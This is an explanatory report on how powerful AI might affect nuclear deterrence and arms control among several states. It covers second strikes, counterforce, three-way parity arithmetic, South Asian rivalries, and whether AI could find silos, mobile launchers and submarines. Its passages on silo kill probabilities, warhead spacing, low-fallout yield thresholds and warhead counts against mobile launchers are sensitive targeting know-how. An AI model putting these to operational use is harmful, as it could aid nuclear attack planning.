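# Nuclear deterrence and arms control among several states with powerful AI

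## What do nuclear deterrence and arms control rest on?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nuclear arms control is the effort to limit nuclear weapons, or the risk of their use, through agreements between the states that have them. Both developed during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each built enough weapons to destroy the other and then negotiated over how many to keep. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and several are also developing powerful AI.

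Analysts disagree about whether AI will upset this arrangement. Much of it depends on knowing where the weapons are, whether an attack is under way and whether an order is genuine. AI might handle such questions better than people do, or fail at them in new ways. For now its role seems modest. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) assume that the nuclear-armed states use AI mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and not for targeting or launch decisions. Secrecy makes this assumption hard to confirm.

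### Retaliation and survival

A deterrent persuades an adversary not to act, either because its goal looks too difficult or uncertain to achieve or because the penalty would outweigh the gain. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on the penalty. Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology and national security at the White House, called the second strike the cornerstone of deterrence in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026). A second strike is a state's ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. If two rivals both have this ability, whichever attacks first will be devastated in return. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction, and Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, writes that it has restrained the great powers since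 the late 1950s.

Nuclear weapons limit how far states can coerce each other, on the view that Winter-Levy takes from the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, though rivals can still compete and even fight. A state that threatens a nuclear-armed rival's territory or the survival of its regime runs a growing risk of nuclear escalation, and the outcome depends less on wealth or numbers than on which side cares more and will bear more risk. He gives the example of the United States, whose economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's but which has limited leverage over Moscow on the issues that matter most to Moscow.

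Deterrence therefore depends on the warheads that would survive an attack. Russia has 40 heavy SS-18 missiles in silos, with up to ten warheads each, and Kristensen and Korda assign 400 warheads to them. An attacker who destroyed those 40 silos, whose locations are known, would eliminate more warheads than Britain or France owns, unless Russia launched the missiles first. Britain keeps at least one submarine on patrol at all times, with about 40 warheads aboard, and an attacker who cannot find it could face retaliation with all 40. A large arsenal in a few exposed places is poorly suited to a second strike, although numbers still matter because more launchers in more places give an attacker more to find.

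### Where the weapons are

A missile in a silo, a hardened underground shaft, can launch quickly, but it cannot move, and rivals know where it is. The United States keeps all 400 of its deployed intercontinental missiles in silos, and each missile carries a single warhead. China has built three new silo fields and now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, though far fewer warheads.

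A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile along roads and can be hidden under netting or bridges, or in tunnels. Russia and China both rely on them. The United States has none because politicians thought the public would never accept nuclear missiles being driven around their cities, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours.

Submarines are the hardest launchers to find. Britain has no other launchers, and France assigns about 240 of its 290 usable warheads to submarines. More than half of America's deployed warheads are on submarines that are at sea or ready to sail. Russia has 13 missile submarines and China has six. India may have begun occasionally sending one out with about a dozen warheads.

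Unlike missiles, bombers can be sent up as a signal and then called back, but they are easy targets on the ground. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers in 2025, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 60 remain.

The warhead estimates below are for January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile includes deployed warheads and usable ones in storage, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

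| State | Deployed | Stockpile | Total | Main launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | Submarines, silos, bombers |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, a few bombers |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 | Submarines, aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | Submarines |
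| India | 12 | 190 | 190 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, a few submarines |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, possibly submarines |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | Land-based missiles |
| All nine | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 | |

China, India and Pakistan have few deployed warheads because they choose to keep most or all of their warheads apart from their missiles. The figures are uncertain, especially for Israel and North Korea, because most of the nine governments publish almost nothing. The long-term trend is clearer. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025; since updated for 2026 by the Federation of American Scientists) puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. Most of the fall came in the 1990s. The total still shrinks a little each year, but only because the United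 States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons. SIPRI's estimate of warheads available for use rose by about 130 during 2025.

### Counterforce and stability

Counterforce is attack aimed at an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command, such as a salvo against China's silo fields, rather than at its cities. A successful counterforce attack, as Pimpale describes it in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, destroys almost all of the enemy's silos, mobile launchers and submarines, leaving too little to deter. A state that could do this to a nuclear rival without suffering unacceptable retaliation would have nuclear primacy over it.

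One answer to counterforce is launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed, so that the missiles aren't destroyed in their silos. Russia and the United States have long kept missiles on high alert for this reason, and they own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads now on such alert. China appears to be following. Kristensen and Korda cite a Pentagon assessment that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars could then corroborate the alert. The drawback is that leaders may have to decide within minutes whether to launch, based on sensor data alone.

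Crisis stability means that no side gains by striking first during a crisis. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and one warhead reliably destroys one silo. Either side could then use ten missiles to destroy all 100 of the other's, along with their 1,000 warheads, and still have 90 missiles left. Both therefore have a reason to fire first. With one warhead per missile, this incentive mostly disappears, because the attacker would have to use all 100 of its own missiles to destroy the other side's 100. Real warheads are less reliable, but this incentive is why many strategists regard multiple-warhead missiles as among the most destabilising weapons ever built.

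Arms-race stability means that no side feels driven to build more weapons because of what its rivals build. The United States and China lack this stability. China is enlarging its arsenal and developing an early-warning system, apparently to secure its second strike. American officials, concerned about both China and Russia, have talked of loading reserve warheads back onto missiles, but had not done so by the end of 2025. This competition can continue even if neither government wants a war.

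American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* argues that lasting stability requires that nobody has an incentive to strike first, that crises stay manageable and that arms races stay under control. These goals can conflict. For example, a state that adds mobile launchers may make a first strike less tempting but provoke its rival into building more.

### Limiting weapons and reducing risk

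Some arms-control treaties cap or ban weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a category of American and Soviet missiles, and the START I agreement of 1991 required large cuts in long-range weapons. Such treaties need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026.

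Risk reduction covers measures that make nuclear use less likely without necessarily cutting arsenals, such as a hotline between leaders or advance notice of a missile test. Governments can pursue such measures even when they cannot agree on limits. For example, on 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, and they announced no talks on cutting weapons.

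China has consistently refused three-way reductions on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller. Daily Sabah put it at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A treaty that caps arsenals has to set a limit for each state, and with numbers this unequal, at least one government will object to any set of limits. Equal ceilings would encourage China to build up, while proportional cuts would formally commit it to a smaller arsenal than the others. A hotline avoids this dispute because a false alarm is equally dangerous to states with 600 warheads and states with 5,000.

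Declarations and modest measures may also help states agree on limits later. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued the same sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping to create the conditions for the treaties of 1987 and 1991. That is plausible, but we can't tell from a single case how much was due to the words and how much to the thaw in relations that produced them.

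### Three ways to cancel a second strike

If deterrence rests on retaliation, AI threatens deterrence to the extent that it helps a state escape retaliation. Winter-Levy and Lalwani see three broad ways it could do this.

An attacker could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they launch, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It would have to locate every weapon that matters, including those on submarines and moving trucks, and hit them all at nearly the same time.

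It could also leave the weapons intact and disable their command and control. Nuclear command and control, often shortened to NC3, covers the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. The American network alone has more than 250 systems on the ground, at sea, in the air and in space, according to an estimate cited by the Modern War Institute at West Point.

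Or the attacker could intercept the missiles in flight, with defences good enough that the rival's threat to retaliate stops being credible.

An attacker can combine all three methods. If a state has *N* warheads, let *s* be the share that survives the first strike, *c* the share of survivors whose crews receive a valid order, and *p* the share of launched warheads that get past the defences. The number that land is *N* × *s* × *c* × *p*. If the state has 600 warheads, close to China's total, and the attacker destroys 90 per cent of them, cuts off half of the rest and shoots down half of those launched, then 600 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 warheads land. Kristensen and Korda estimate that most of the warheads on China's newer long-range missiles probably have yields of several hundred kilotons, so 15 of them could devastate 15 cities. An attacker could therefore do very well with all three methods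 and still face a catastrophe. But partial successes multiply, and a defence that would be hopeless against 600 warheads might look adequate against 15.

### What a decisive AI lead would be

As long as nuclear deterrence holds, it limits what even a much stronger state can impose on a nuclear-armed rival, and therefore what a state can gain by winning an AI race. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, will end this limit. They call nuclear deterrence, rather than the technology itself, the most important element of the race between the United States and China.

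A decisive AI lead is an advantage in AI large and lasting enough to let one state dominate all others, including nuclear-armed ones. To dominate nuclear-armed states, Pimpale argues, the leader must be able to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without taking unacceptable damage in return.

Calling AI powerful but not decisive therefore excludes a world in which one government can disable its rivals' forces at will and keep doing so. AI could still transform economies and conventional armies, and one state could stay ahead for years. A breakthrough could expose some submarines until their owners adapted. A leading state might even be able to disarm North Korea, which has about 60 warheads and no operational missile submarine, while remaining just as vulnerable to Russia. The absence of a dominant state also does not guarantee that deterrence works. If two rivals could each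 destroy the other's forces by striking first, neither would dominate, and both would have reason to fear waiting.

### The competing claims

According to one account, AI will make nuclear deterrence obsolete because a state with sufficiently advanced AI could find its rivals' weapons, disable their command systems or intercept their missiles. Pimpale argues that a large AI lead could undo the mutual vulnerability that has restrained the great powers.

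Others expect deterrence to survive but become less stable. In this view, which the Modern War Institute has published, AI speeds up the contest between hiding weapons and finding them and fills it with deception. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that arms races, miscalculation and machine speed could make human leaders more likely to choose war.

The remaining claim is that AI will change little, because nuclear forces have built-in redundancy and states will respond to each new way of finding weapons with new ways of hiding them. Much of the argument for this claim comes from Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who think AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence.

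## How does deterrence change with three or more rivals?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could plan almost entirely around each other. Each built more than 20,000 nuclear weapons, while China, France, Israel and Britain each had at most a few hundred. China's nuclear build-up is ending this two-sided arrangement. In Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age*, the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich compares the change to the three-body problem in physics. Astronomers can readily predict how two bodies will move under each other's gravity, but nobody has found a general solution for three.

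A state with several nuclear enemies may not know which one has attacked it, particularly if its early-warning system is poor. An article in War on the Rocks argues that this doubt weakens deterrence because the victim can't retaliate with confidence. Preparations against one rival can also alarm another. Einhorn and Sidhu's *The Strategic Chain* (2017), a Brookings Institution study, reports that when South Korea chose to deploy THAAD, an American missile-defence system, against North Korean missiles, China suspected that Seoul was siding with Washington.

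A third state could make a first strike less attractive, because the attacker would use up weapons it needs against the third. Acton and Panda (2026) write in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* that American planners generally assume destroying one silo takes two warheads. At that rate, Russia would spend 800 of its 1,796 deployed warheads on America's 400 missile silos and destroy only 400 American warheads. It would then be weaker against China, and American submarines could still retaliate.

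Krepinevich doubts that this would restrain a leader who expects to be attacked anyway. Such a leader is comparing striking first with being struck first, and a state that loses much of its arsenal to one rival's attack is exposed to the other. A third rival may therefore discourage a planned attack in calm times but add to the panic in a crisis.

### The parity problem

Parity means having arsenals of similar size. Washington and Moscow have sought it since their first talks on limiting long-range weapons in 1969. American governments also wanted it so that allies wouldn't think the United States was weaker than the Soviet Union.

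Suppose that three states have arsenals of size *A*, *B* and *C*, and that each wants to match its two rivals combined in case they act together. The first state needs *A* = *B* + *C*, and the second needs *B* = *A* + *C*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *A* = *A* + 2*C*, so both states can have what they want only if *C* is zero and the third state has no weapons. If the third state also wants to match the other two, all three arsenals must be zero.

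The difficulty of matching two rivals combined hardly mattered in the Cold War. When two states have equal arsenals, each falls short of that target by the size of the third state's arsenal. Two superpowers with 20,000 weapons each would therefore be only about 1.5 per cent short if the third state had 300. But if all three states have 1,550 deployed warheads, the limit under New START, each has half of what it wants. Krepinevich expects the United States to consider adding another 1,550 and Russia to want the same. If Russia tried to match 3,100 American warheads and 1,550 Chinese ones, it would need 4,650, and the American target would then rise to 6,200. Each round adds another 1,550, and nobody reaches parity.

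The actual numbers are lower, because the Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. In *Optimal Deterrence*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Acton writes that the United States could deploy roughly 1,000 more warheads fairly quickly, mostly from its reserves. That would bring its deployed total to about 2,770, close to the sum of Russia's present deployment and China's expected arsenal. But Acton and Panda think Russia would probably respond in kind, partly because it regards parity with the United States as politically important. To go much further, the United States would eventually need new warheads. Its goal is to make 80 plutonium cores a year, but Los Alamos, the laboratory that makes them now, has recently made fewer than ten a year.

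The same arithmetic makes a treaty hard to reach. If the United States wants to match both rivals combined, it can't accept the same limit as each of them, and neither rival will accept a lower limit than the United States. China refuses three-way limits in any case.

Krepinevich also suggests that low limits could tempt India or Pakistan to try to match the three leading nuclear powers, and that they would be unable to if those three each deployed perhaps 6,000 warheads. This seems a bad trade-off, because the three would deploy 18,000 warheads, more than four times as many as all nine nuclear states deploy today, to prevent build-ups that might never happen.

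### How many weapons are enough?

Because deterrence depends on surviving warheads, a state does not need to match its rivals' numbers. In *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*, Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023) highlight a statement by Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined to deter them.

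Krepinevich argues that a second rival raises the number of weapons a state needs to have left after a surprise attack. In 1964 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that 400 surviving weapons could destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Krepinevich supposes that an American force of 1,550 weapons would still have 400 left after a surprise attack. If the United States fired all 400 at China, it would have none left to deter Russia. It would therefore need 800 surviving weapons, and arguably 3,100 before the attack.

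The number of warheads that survive an attack is *N* × *s*, where *N* is the size of the arsenal and *s* is the share that survives. Krepinevich's example assumes that *s* stays at about 0.26, but it is much higher for submarines at sea. Submarines carry more than half of America's 1,770 deployed warheads. If all those submarines were at sea and undetected when the attack came, more than 885 warheads would survive without any build-up. Krepinevich acknowledges that submarines may solve the problem but notes that they must eventually return to base. Their need to return matters more in a long war than in an attacker's decision whether to start one.

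How many warheads a state needs to deter several rivals depends largely on what it targets. The United States aims many of its warheads at its rivals' nuclear forces, and Acton argues that these targets largely determine how many warheads it needs, because they are the most numerous. In 2021, satellite images revealed about 230 new silos in two Chinese fields. At two warheads per silo, the United States would need about 460 more warheads to cover them. If it targeted only conventional forces and the industry that supports them, as Acton recommends, the new silos would add no targets. The parity problem therefore returns if every state targets its rivals' weapons, and it is worse because each silo takes two warheads to destroy.

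Other analysts think the United States needs more warheads. Greg Weaver, in a paper for the Atlantic Council, concludes that deterring China and Russia together may require more than 1,550 deployed warheads. One reason to keep counterforce is to protect allies. Estonia may not believe that an American president would risk nuclear war on its behalf unless the United States could limit the damage to itself. Acton replies that the United States couldn't limit the damage enough to matter, because China and Russia can hide mobile missiles, launch before American warheads land, or build more. A larger arsenal also won't reassure allies for long if they doubt America's will to defend them.

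Acton and Panda decline to settle the argument because nobody has used nuclear weapons in war for more than eighty years, which leaves little evidence. Acton's reply is the stronger one at present, but it depends on *s*, the share of weapons that would survive an attack, staying high. A state that needs 800 surviving weapons must have 1,600 if half would survive, and 3,200 if only a quarter would. Acton and Panda warn that China's use of advanced AI in surveillance could threaten American submarines, or appear to. Fear of what AI might find could therefore lead even states that have given up counterforce to build more weapons.

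### From Washington to Islamabad

Einhorn and Sidhu, who consulted scholars and former officials from the United States, China, India and Pakistan, describe the four countries as a "strategic chain". Pakistan responds to India, India responds to Pakistan and China, and China responds to India and the United States.

China seems to have long relied on what some of its experts call "uncertain retaliation". It had enough weapons to make an attacker doubt that it could destroy them all, but not enough to guarantee a response. American missile defences and fast conventional missiles made this look inadequate. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) studied Chinese-language debates and found that strategists increasingly regard America's non-nuclear weapons as a threat to China's nuclear forces. The Center for European Policy Analysis likewise calls American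 decisions the key driver of China's nuclear posture.

A report from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) instead attributes the shift in Chinese policy mainly to changing political considerations within China. Both explanations may be partly right, since China's leaders may not be motivated by the concerns that strategists write about. To the extent that the Carnegie explanation is right, American restraint would do less to slow China down.

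India has reacted more by extending the range of its missiles than by building more of them. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), India enlarged its arsenal only slightly in 2025 but is increasingly developing weapons that can reach all of China. Pakistan is developing new missiles and accumulating material for warheads, so its arsenal may grow over the coming decade. The reaction seems to weaken from China to India and Pakistan. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024, and neither India's nor Pakistan's has grown comparably.

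The chain may do more harm by blocking restraint. India has resisted limits agreed with Pakistan alone because they would also restrict its options against China, and Pakistan is unlikely to hold back unless India does. Einhorn and Sidhu also list obstacles that have little to do with third countries, such as old conflicts and domestic pressure. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore not automatically lead to one between India and Pakistan.

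The other nuclear states also have links to rivals and allies. Russia has threatened to expand its arsenal in response to Golden Dome, Donald Trump's plan to defend the United States against any missile attack. North Korea is testing missiles that can manoeuvre around defences, and SIPRI estimates that it may have assembled 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more. Britain plans a larger stockpile and is buying 12 aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. In March 2026 Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in the number of French warheads. Germany and several other European states want closer nuclear cooperation with France and Britain, to supplement American protection.

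### Small arsenals and weak AI

AI could widen the gap between the strongest nuclear states and the weakest. If an attacker destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's deployed warheads, about 180 would be left. Destroying the same share of North Korea's 60 would leave six. A small state therefore has more to fear from any improvement in its rival's ability to find weapons. If it has little AI expertise, it may also struggle to judge how good that ability is. Mistaken fears can be as dangerous as justified ones because leaders will act on them too.

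In a crisis, a smaller state that feared for its nuclear forces could take the same steps that Acton says China or Russia might take, such as moving its mobile missiles out of their bases. This makes the missiles harder to find, but it can also look like preparation for an attack and so provoke one.

Leaders could also authorise their officers in advance to launch if an attack kills the leadership. The rival then gains less by killing the leaders, but more people can start a nuclear war. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 officers have this authority and that each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of using it wrongly during a crisis. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 per cent, and it rises with each officer added.

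The third option is to raise the alert level, perhaps as far as launch on warning. War on the Rocks makes this point about smaller states that fear technologically advanced enemies, but does not mention AI. Launch on warning is especially dangerous for these states because their warning systems may be poor.

These measures aren't always destabilising. A rival that knows it can't find dispersed missiles has less reason to attack. Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles, which gives its leaders time to think. The danger is greatest if a state waits for a crisis and then disperses its weapons in a hurry.

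### Who has military AI?

There is little public evidence about AI in the armed forces of nuclear states other than the United States and China, and most of it concerns conventional war. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) give several examples in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, a commentary for the US Irregular Warfare Center. Israel used AI systems called Lavender and Gospel to generate targets in Gaza. An Indian officer acknowledged that India used an AI targeting system in its strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, and claimed that it was 94 per cent accurate. The commentary doesn't explain how this accuracy was measured.

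Nazir and Imtiaz also report that the Indian navy is putting AI into the management systems of nuclear-capable warships. However, they describe China's navy in almost the same way and cite the same SIPRI study for both, so one of the two descriptions may be a mistake. They say Pakistan is also integrating AI into its forces, but they name no system. Pakistan has warned the United Nations about AI in nuclear weapons. They say little about North Korea beyond its interest in how others use AI. They assert that all nine nuclear states are building or deploying AI systems that shorten decision time, but they give no British or French example, and their section on Russia is about fast missiles and anti-satellite weapons.

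In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that Russia treats deterrence as continuous pressure, applied in peace and war by military and nonmilitary means. Russian software that reflects this view and American software might each misinterpret the other country's moves, even if both worked as intended. Zatsepina makes no claim about which AI systems Russia's nuclear forces actually use.

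The India–Pakistan conflict is the closest we have to a real test of what happens when one nuclear state uses AI-assisted conventional weapons against another. According to SIPRI, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. SIPRI does not say whether AI helped to choose them. Fabricated recordings and images added to the confusion, but both governments took steps to avoid escalation. This is mildly reassuring, though it was one short conflict, and India's lead over Pakistan in AI is probably much smaller than America's over North Korea.

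### Weaker states or the leaders?

Shawn Rostker suggests in *Nuclear Shadows Over South Asia* that the triangle of China, India and Pakistan arguably poses a more serious threat of nuclear use than the competition between China, Russia and the United States. Recent fighting supports his view, since India and Pakistan have bombed each other's territory, which the three leading powers have avoided doing to one another. A smaller arsenal also gives a frightened government less margin for error.

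A war between the leading states would do far more damage than one between weaker states. Russia and the United States own about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, and Acton expects a full-scale nuclear war to leave hundreds of millions of people dead or dying in China or Russia. If such a war would kill ten times as many people as one in South Asia, the South Asian war would have to be ten times as likely to be equally dangerous, and nobody can estimate either probability that precisely. Nuclear weapons are probably more likely to be used next in a weaker state, but rivalry between the leading states seems more dangerous overall. That rivalry also makes weaker states less secure, because satellites and software developed by the United States to track Chinese missile launchers could be used to look for North Korean ones.

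## Could AI find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces?

States protect their nuclear weapons against a disarming attack by hardening them, hiding them, or owning so many that some will survive. Much of today's debate about whether technology is defeating these methods goes back to *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the American political scientists Lieber and Press. They argued that accurate missiles defeat hardening and better sensors defeat hiding, while arms cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons for an attacker to hit. They mention AI only as one of several products of the computer revolution, so their numbers mostly measure how far the danger had grown before modern AI.

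### Silos

Rivals already know where each other's silos are, so an attacker doesn't need AI to find them. Silos are hard to destroy because a warhead must explode very close to them. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead on an American land-based missile had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a typical hardened silo in 1985 and over a 74 per cent chance in 2017. For the best submarine-launched warhead, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent. Their policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives about 90 per cent for the submarine-launched warhead in 2017, probably because it assumes a more reliable missile.

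If one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, the chance that two both fail is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so about 8 silos out of 200 would survive. Attackers once had little to gain from adding a third warhead, because earlier explosions could destroy it. An explosion near the ground creates a dust cloud within 6 to 8 seconds that can destroy later warheads for about 20 minutes. Warheads must also arrive at least 3 to 5 seconds apart, or one explosion may destroy the next warhead. This is less of a problem now because the dust protects a surviving silo only after a near miss, and better accuracy has made near misses rare.

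Most of the remaining failures are malfunctions. American crews can now reassign a failed missile's targets to a spare missile within minutes. Newer fuses also correct for a warhead that is about to land short or long by changing the height at which it explodes. Lieber and Press modelled these improvements against 100 hardened shelters for mobile missiles and 200 silos:

| Attack | Shelters left, of 100 | Silos left, of 200 |
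|---|---|---|
| 1985 land-based missiles, two warheads per target | 8 | 42 |
| Modern submarine missiles, two large warheads per target, failed missiles replaced | 0 | 0 |
| Modern submarine missiles, three large warheads per target | 0 | 0 |
| Modern submarine missiles with new fuses, two smaller warheads per target | 0 | 1 |

The model leaves out mistakes in intelligence and the skill of the attacking crews. In a study of American counterforce, Leitenberg (2026) also lists bias as a constraint. Bias is an error that shifts every warhead in the same direction, so firing a second one at the same silo does not correct it.

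More importantly, the model assumes that the missiles are still in their silos. The defender's main answer is launch on warning, which means firing the missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive. Pimpale thinks an attacker could beat this by using submarines near the coast, whose missiles could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a reply. In his scenario, AI mainly helps by speeding up the design of better guidance and making weapons cheaper. But silos were arguably in danger long before AI. He also cites a secret American study from 1983, which found that under generous assumptions the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

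Accuracy also affects how many civilians an attack would kill. A large warhead that explodes low enough to destroy a silo sucks up debris and spreads radioactive fallout. A very small one can explode high enough to avoid heavy fallout and still destroy the silo, but only if it is extremely accurate. Lieber and Press calculate that the warhead could be no larger than 0.35 kilotons. At about that size, half of the weapons would have to land within 10 to 15 metres of the target.

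They compared two attacks on five imaginary hardened sites in North Korea. Both had a better than 95 per cent chance of destroying any given site. The first, using ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level, would kill millions of people across the Korean peninsula. The second, using twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploding in the air, would kill about as many as a conventional campaign if the sites were outside cities. Pimpale likewise thinks small warheads could reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to consider an attack.

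The low-fallout attack is much less plausible against Russian or Chinese silos. It relies on bombs dropped by aircraft, which would have to get past strong air defences and would arrive far too slowly to destroy missiles on alert before they launched. Shelters for mobile missiles are weaker, and a warhead of up to 50 kilotons could destroy one without much fallout, but an attacker would need to know which shelters were occupied.

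### Bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine damaged Russian nuclear-capable bombers with drones launched from trucks it had smuggled deep into Russia. According to Ukraine's security service, operators flew the drones remotely, and some drones that lost their signal continued along a preset route with the help of AI. If this is right, AI helped some drones finish their attack, but Ukraine did not need it to find the bombers, because they stood in the open at well-known bases.

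The attack showed that cheap, non-nuclear weapons can destroy part of a nuclear arsenal, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The attack hardly affected Russia's second-strike capability, which depends mainly on missiles. Submarines and mobile launchers would be harder to attack this way because they are harder to find.

### Mobile launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Crews of mobile launchers can drive in short bursts at night or under cloud, then hide. Radar satellites have since made it harder to move undetected, because they work in the dark and through clouds, and engineers can now process their data to reveal moving trucks.

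Lieber and Press modelled an American search for launchers in North Korea. A radar satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres of the peninsula on either side could see, on average, 90 per cent of the country's roads. If the United States and its allies shared their satellites, useful passes might come as little as 24 minutes apart. Four drones circling 80 kilometres outside the country could continuously watch 54 per cent of the roads. Once another sensor had reported a vehicle, four stealthy drones inside the country could reach and identify it within five minutes on 84 per cent of the roads. Together, the eight drones covered 97 per cent of the roads.

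That does not mean an attacker would find 97 per cent of the launchers, because a launcher in a tunnel is not on a visible road and North Korea might shoot down the drones. China is about eighty times as large as North Korea and has much better air defences, so the result is weak evidence about whether an attacker could find Chinese launchers.

AI could help most with sorting the images. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so engineers have plenty of pictures to train software to recognise them. Faster recognition matters because a sighting soon goes out of date.

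Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and one warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres. If the last sighting is *t* hours old, the launcher could be anywhere within 60*t* kilometres, and covering that circle takes at least (60*t* / 4)² warheads. That minimum is 36 warheads after 24 minutes and two after five minutes. Real launchers mostly stay near roads, which reduces the area to cover, but delay has a similar effect.

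The attacker's intercontinental missile also takes about half an hour to arrive. By then our launcher could be 30 kilometres away, so the attacker would need 57 warheads to cover the area it could have reached. To use fewer, the attacker would have to fire from much closer, or keep tracking the launcher and redirect the warhead in flight. The defender can make both harder with faster trucks. Doubling their speed quadruples the area they can reach in a given time, which is why Winter-Levy counts speed among the useful low-tech defences.

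Other defences are also simple. A state can hang netting over roads, build decoys, or attack satellites in a crisis to create gaps in coverage. Nikita Lalwani takes several of these examples from the researcher Thomas MacDonald, and Winter-Levy notes that many such defences don't require technology as sophisticated as the attacker's. Lieber and Press reply that many defences create new weaknesses. For example, crews who avoid coastal roads are safer from offshore drones but crowd into a smaller area inland. Crews who rarely use their radios are harder to find, but an attacker can more easily cut them off from their leaders.

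Pimpale expects satellites and AI image analysis to find most dispersed launchers, though he concedes that defenders could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. He also points out that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime. An attacker with complete surprise could bomb the garrisons, so Russia and China have good reason to keep some launchers away from their bases at all times. North Korea faces a harder problem because it has fewer launchers and less room to hide them.

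### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mainly find submarines by listening for them, which is difficult. Finabel (2026), a European military research centre, reports that America's Cold War network of seabed listening posts could, at its best, place a submarine within a radius of about 97 kilometres. Aircraft then had to search nearly 30,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Belgium, with floating microphones and short-range magnetic detectors.

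Submarines have not always been safe. Lieber and Press report that during parts of the Cold War, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine throughout its patrol. The Soviet navy discovered this in the late 1960s and needed more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. It then kept its submarines in protected waters near home, called bastions.

AI might help a navy find submarines by combining faint signals that mean little separately, such as a sound, a magnetic disturbance and a slight wake in a satellite's radar image. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of uncrewed vessels to find and follow submarines. China is already building a network of sensors from the seabed to space, according to Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims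 to turn the ocean transparent*. Horowitz's congressional testimony, *China's Undersea Strategy* (2026), describes China's undersea build-up as arguably the most consequential by any country since the Cold War.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, nevertheless expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years, partly because searches for them produce false alarms. Software searching a large area must decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a signal comes from a submarine. If it makes a million such decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in 100,000, it will produce 240 false alarms a day in a search for perhaps a dozen boats. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but it will then miss more real submarines. Better AI can improve this trade-off, but background noise and the way the ocean distorts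 sound limit how far.

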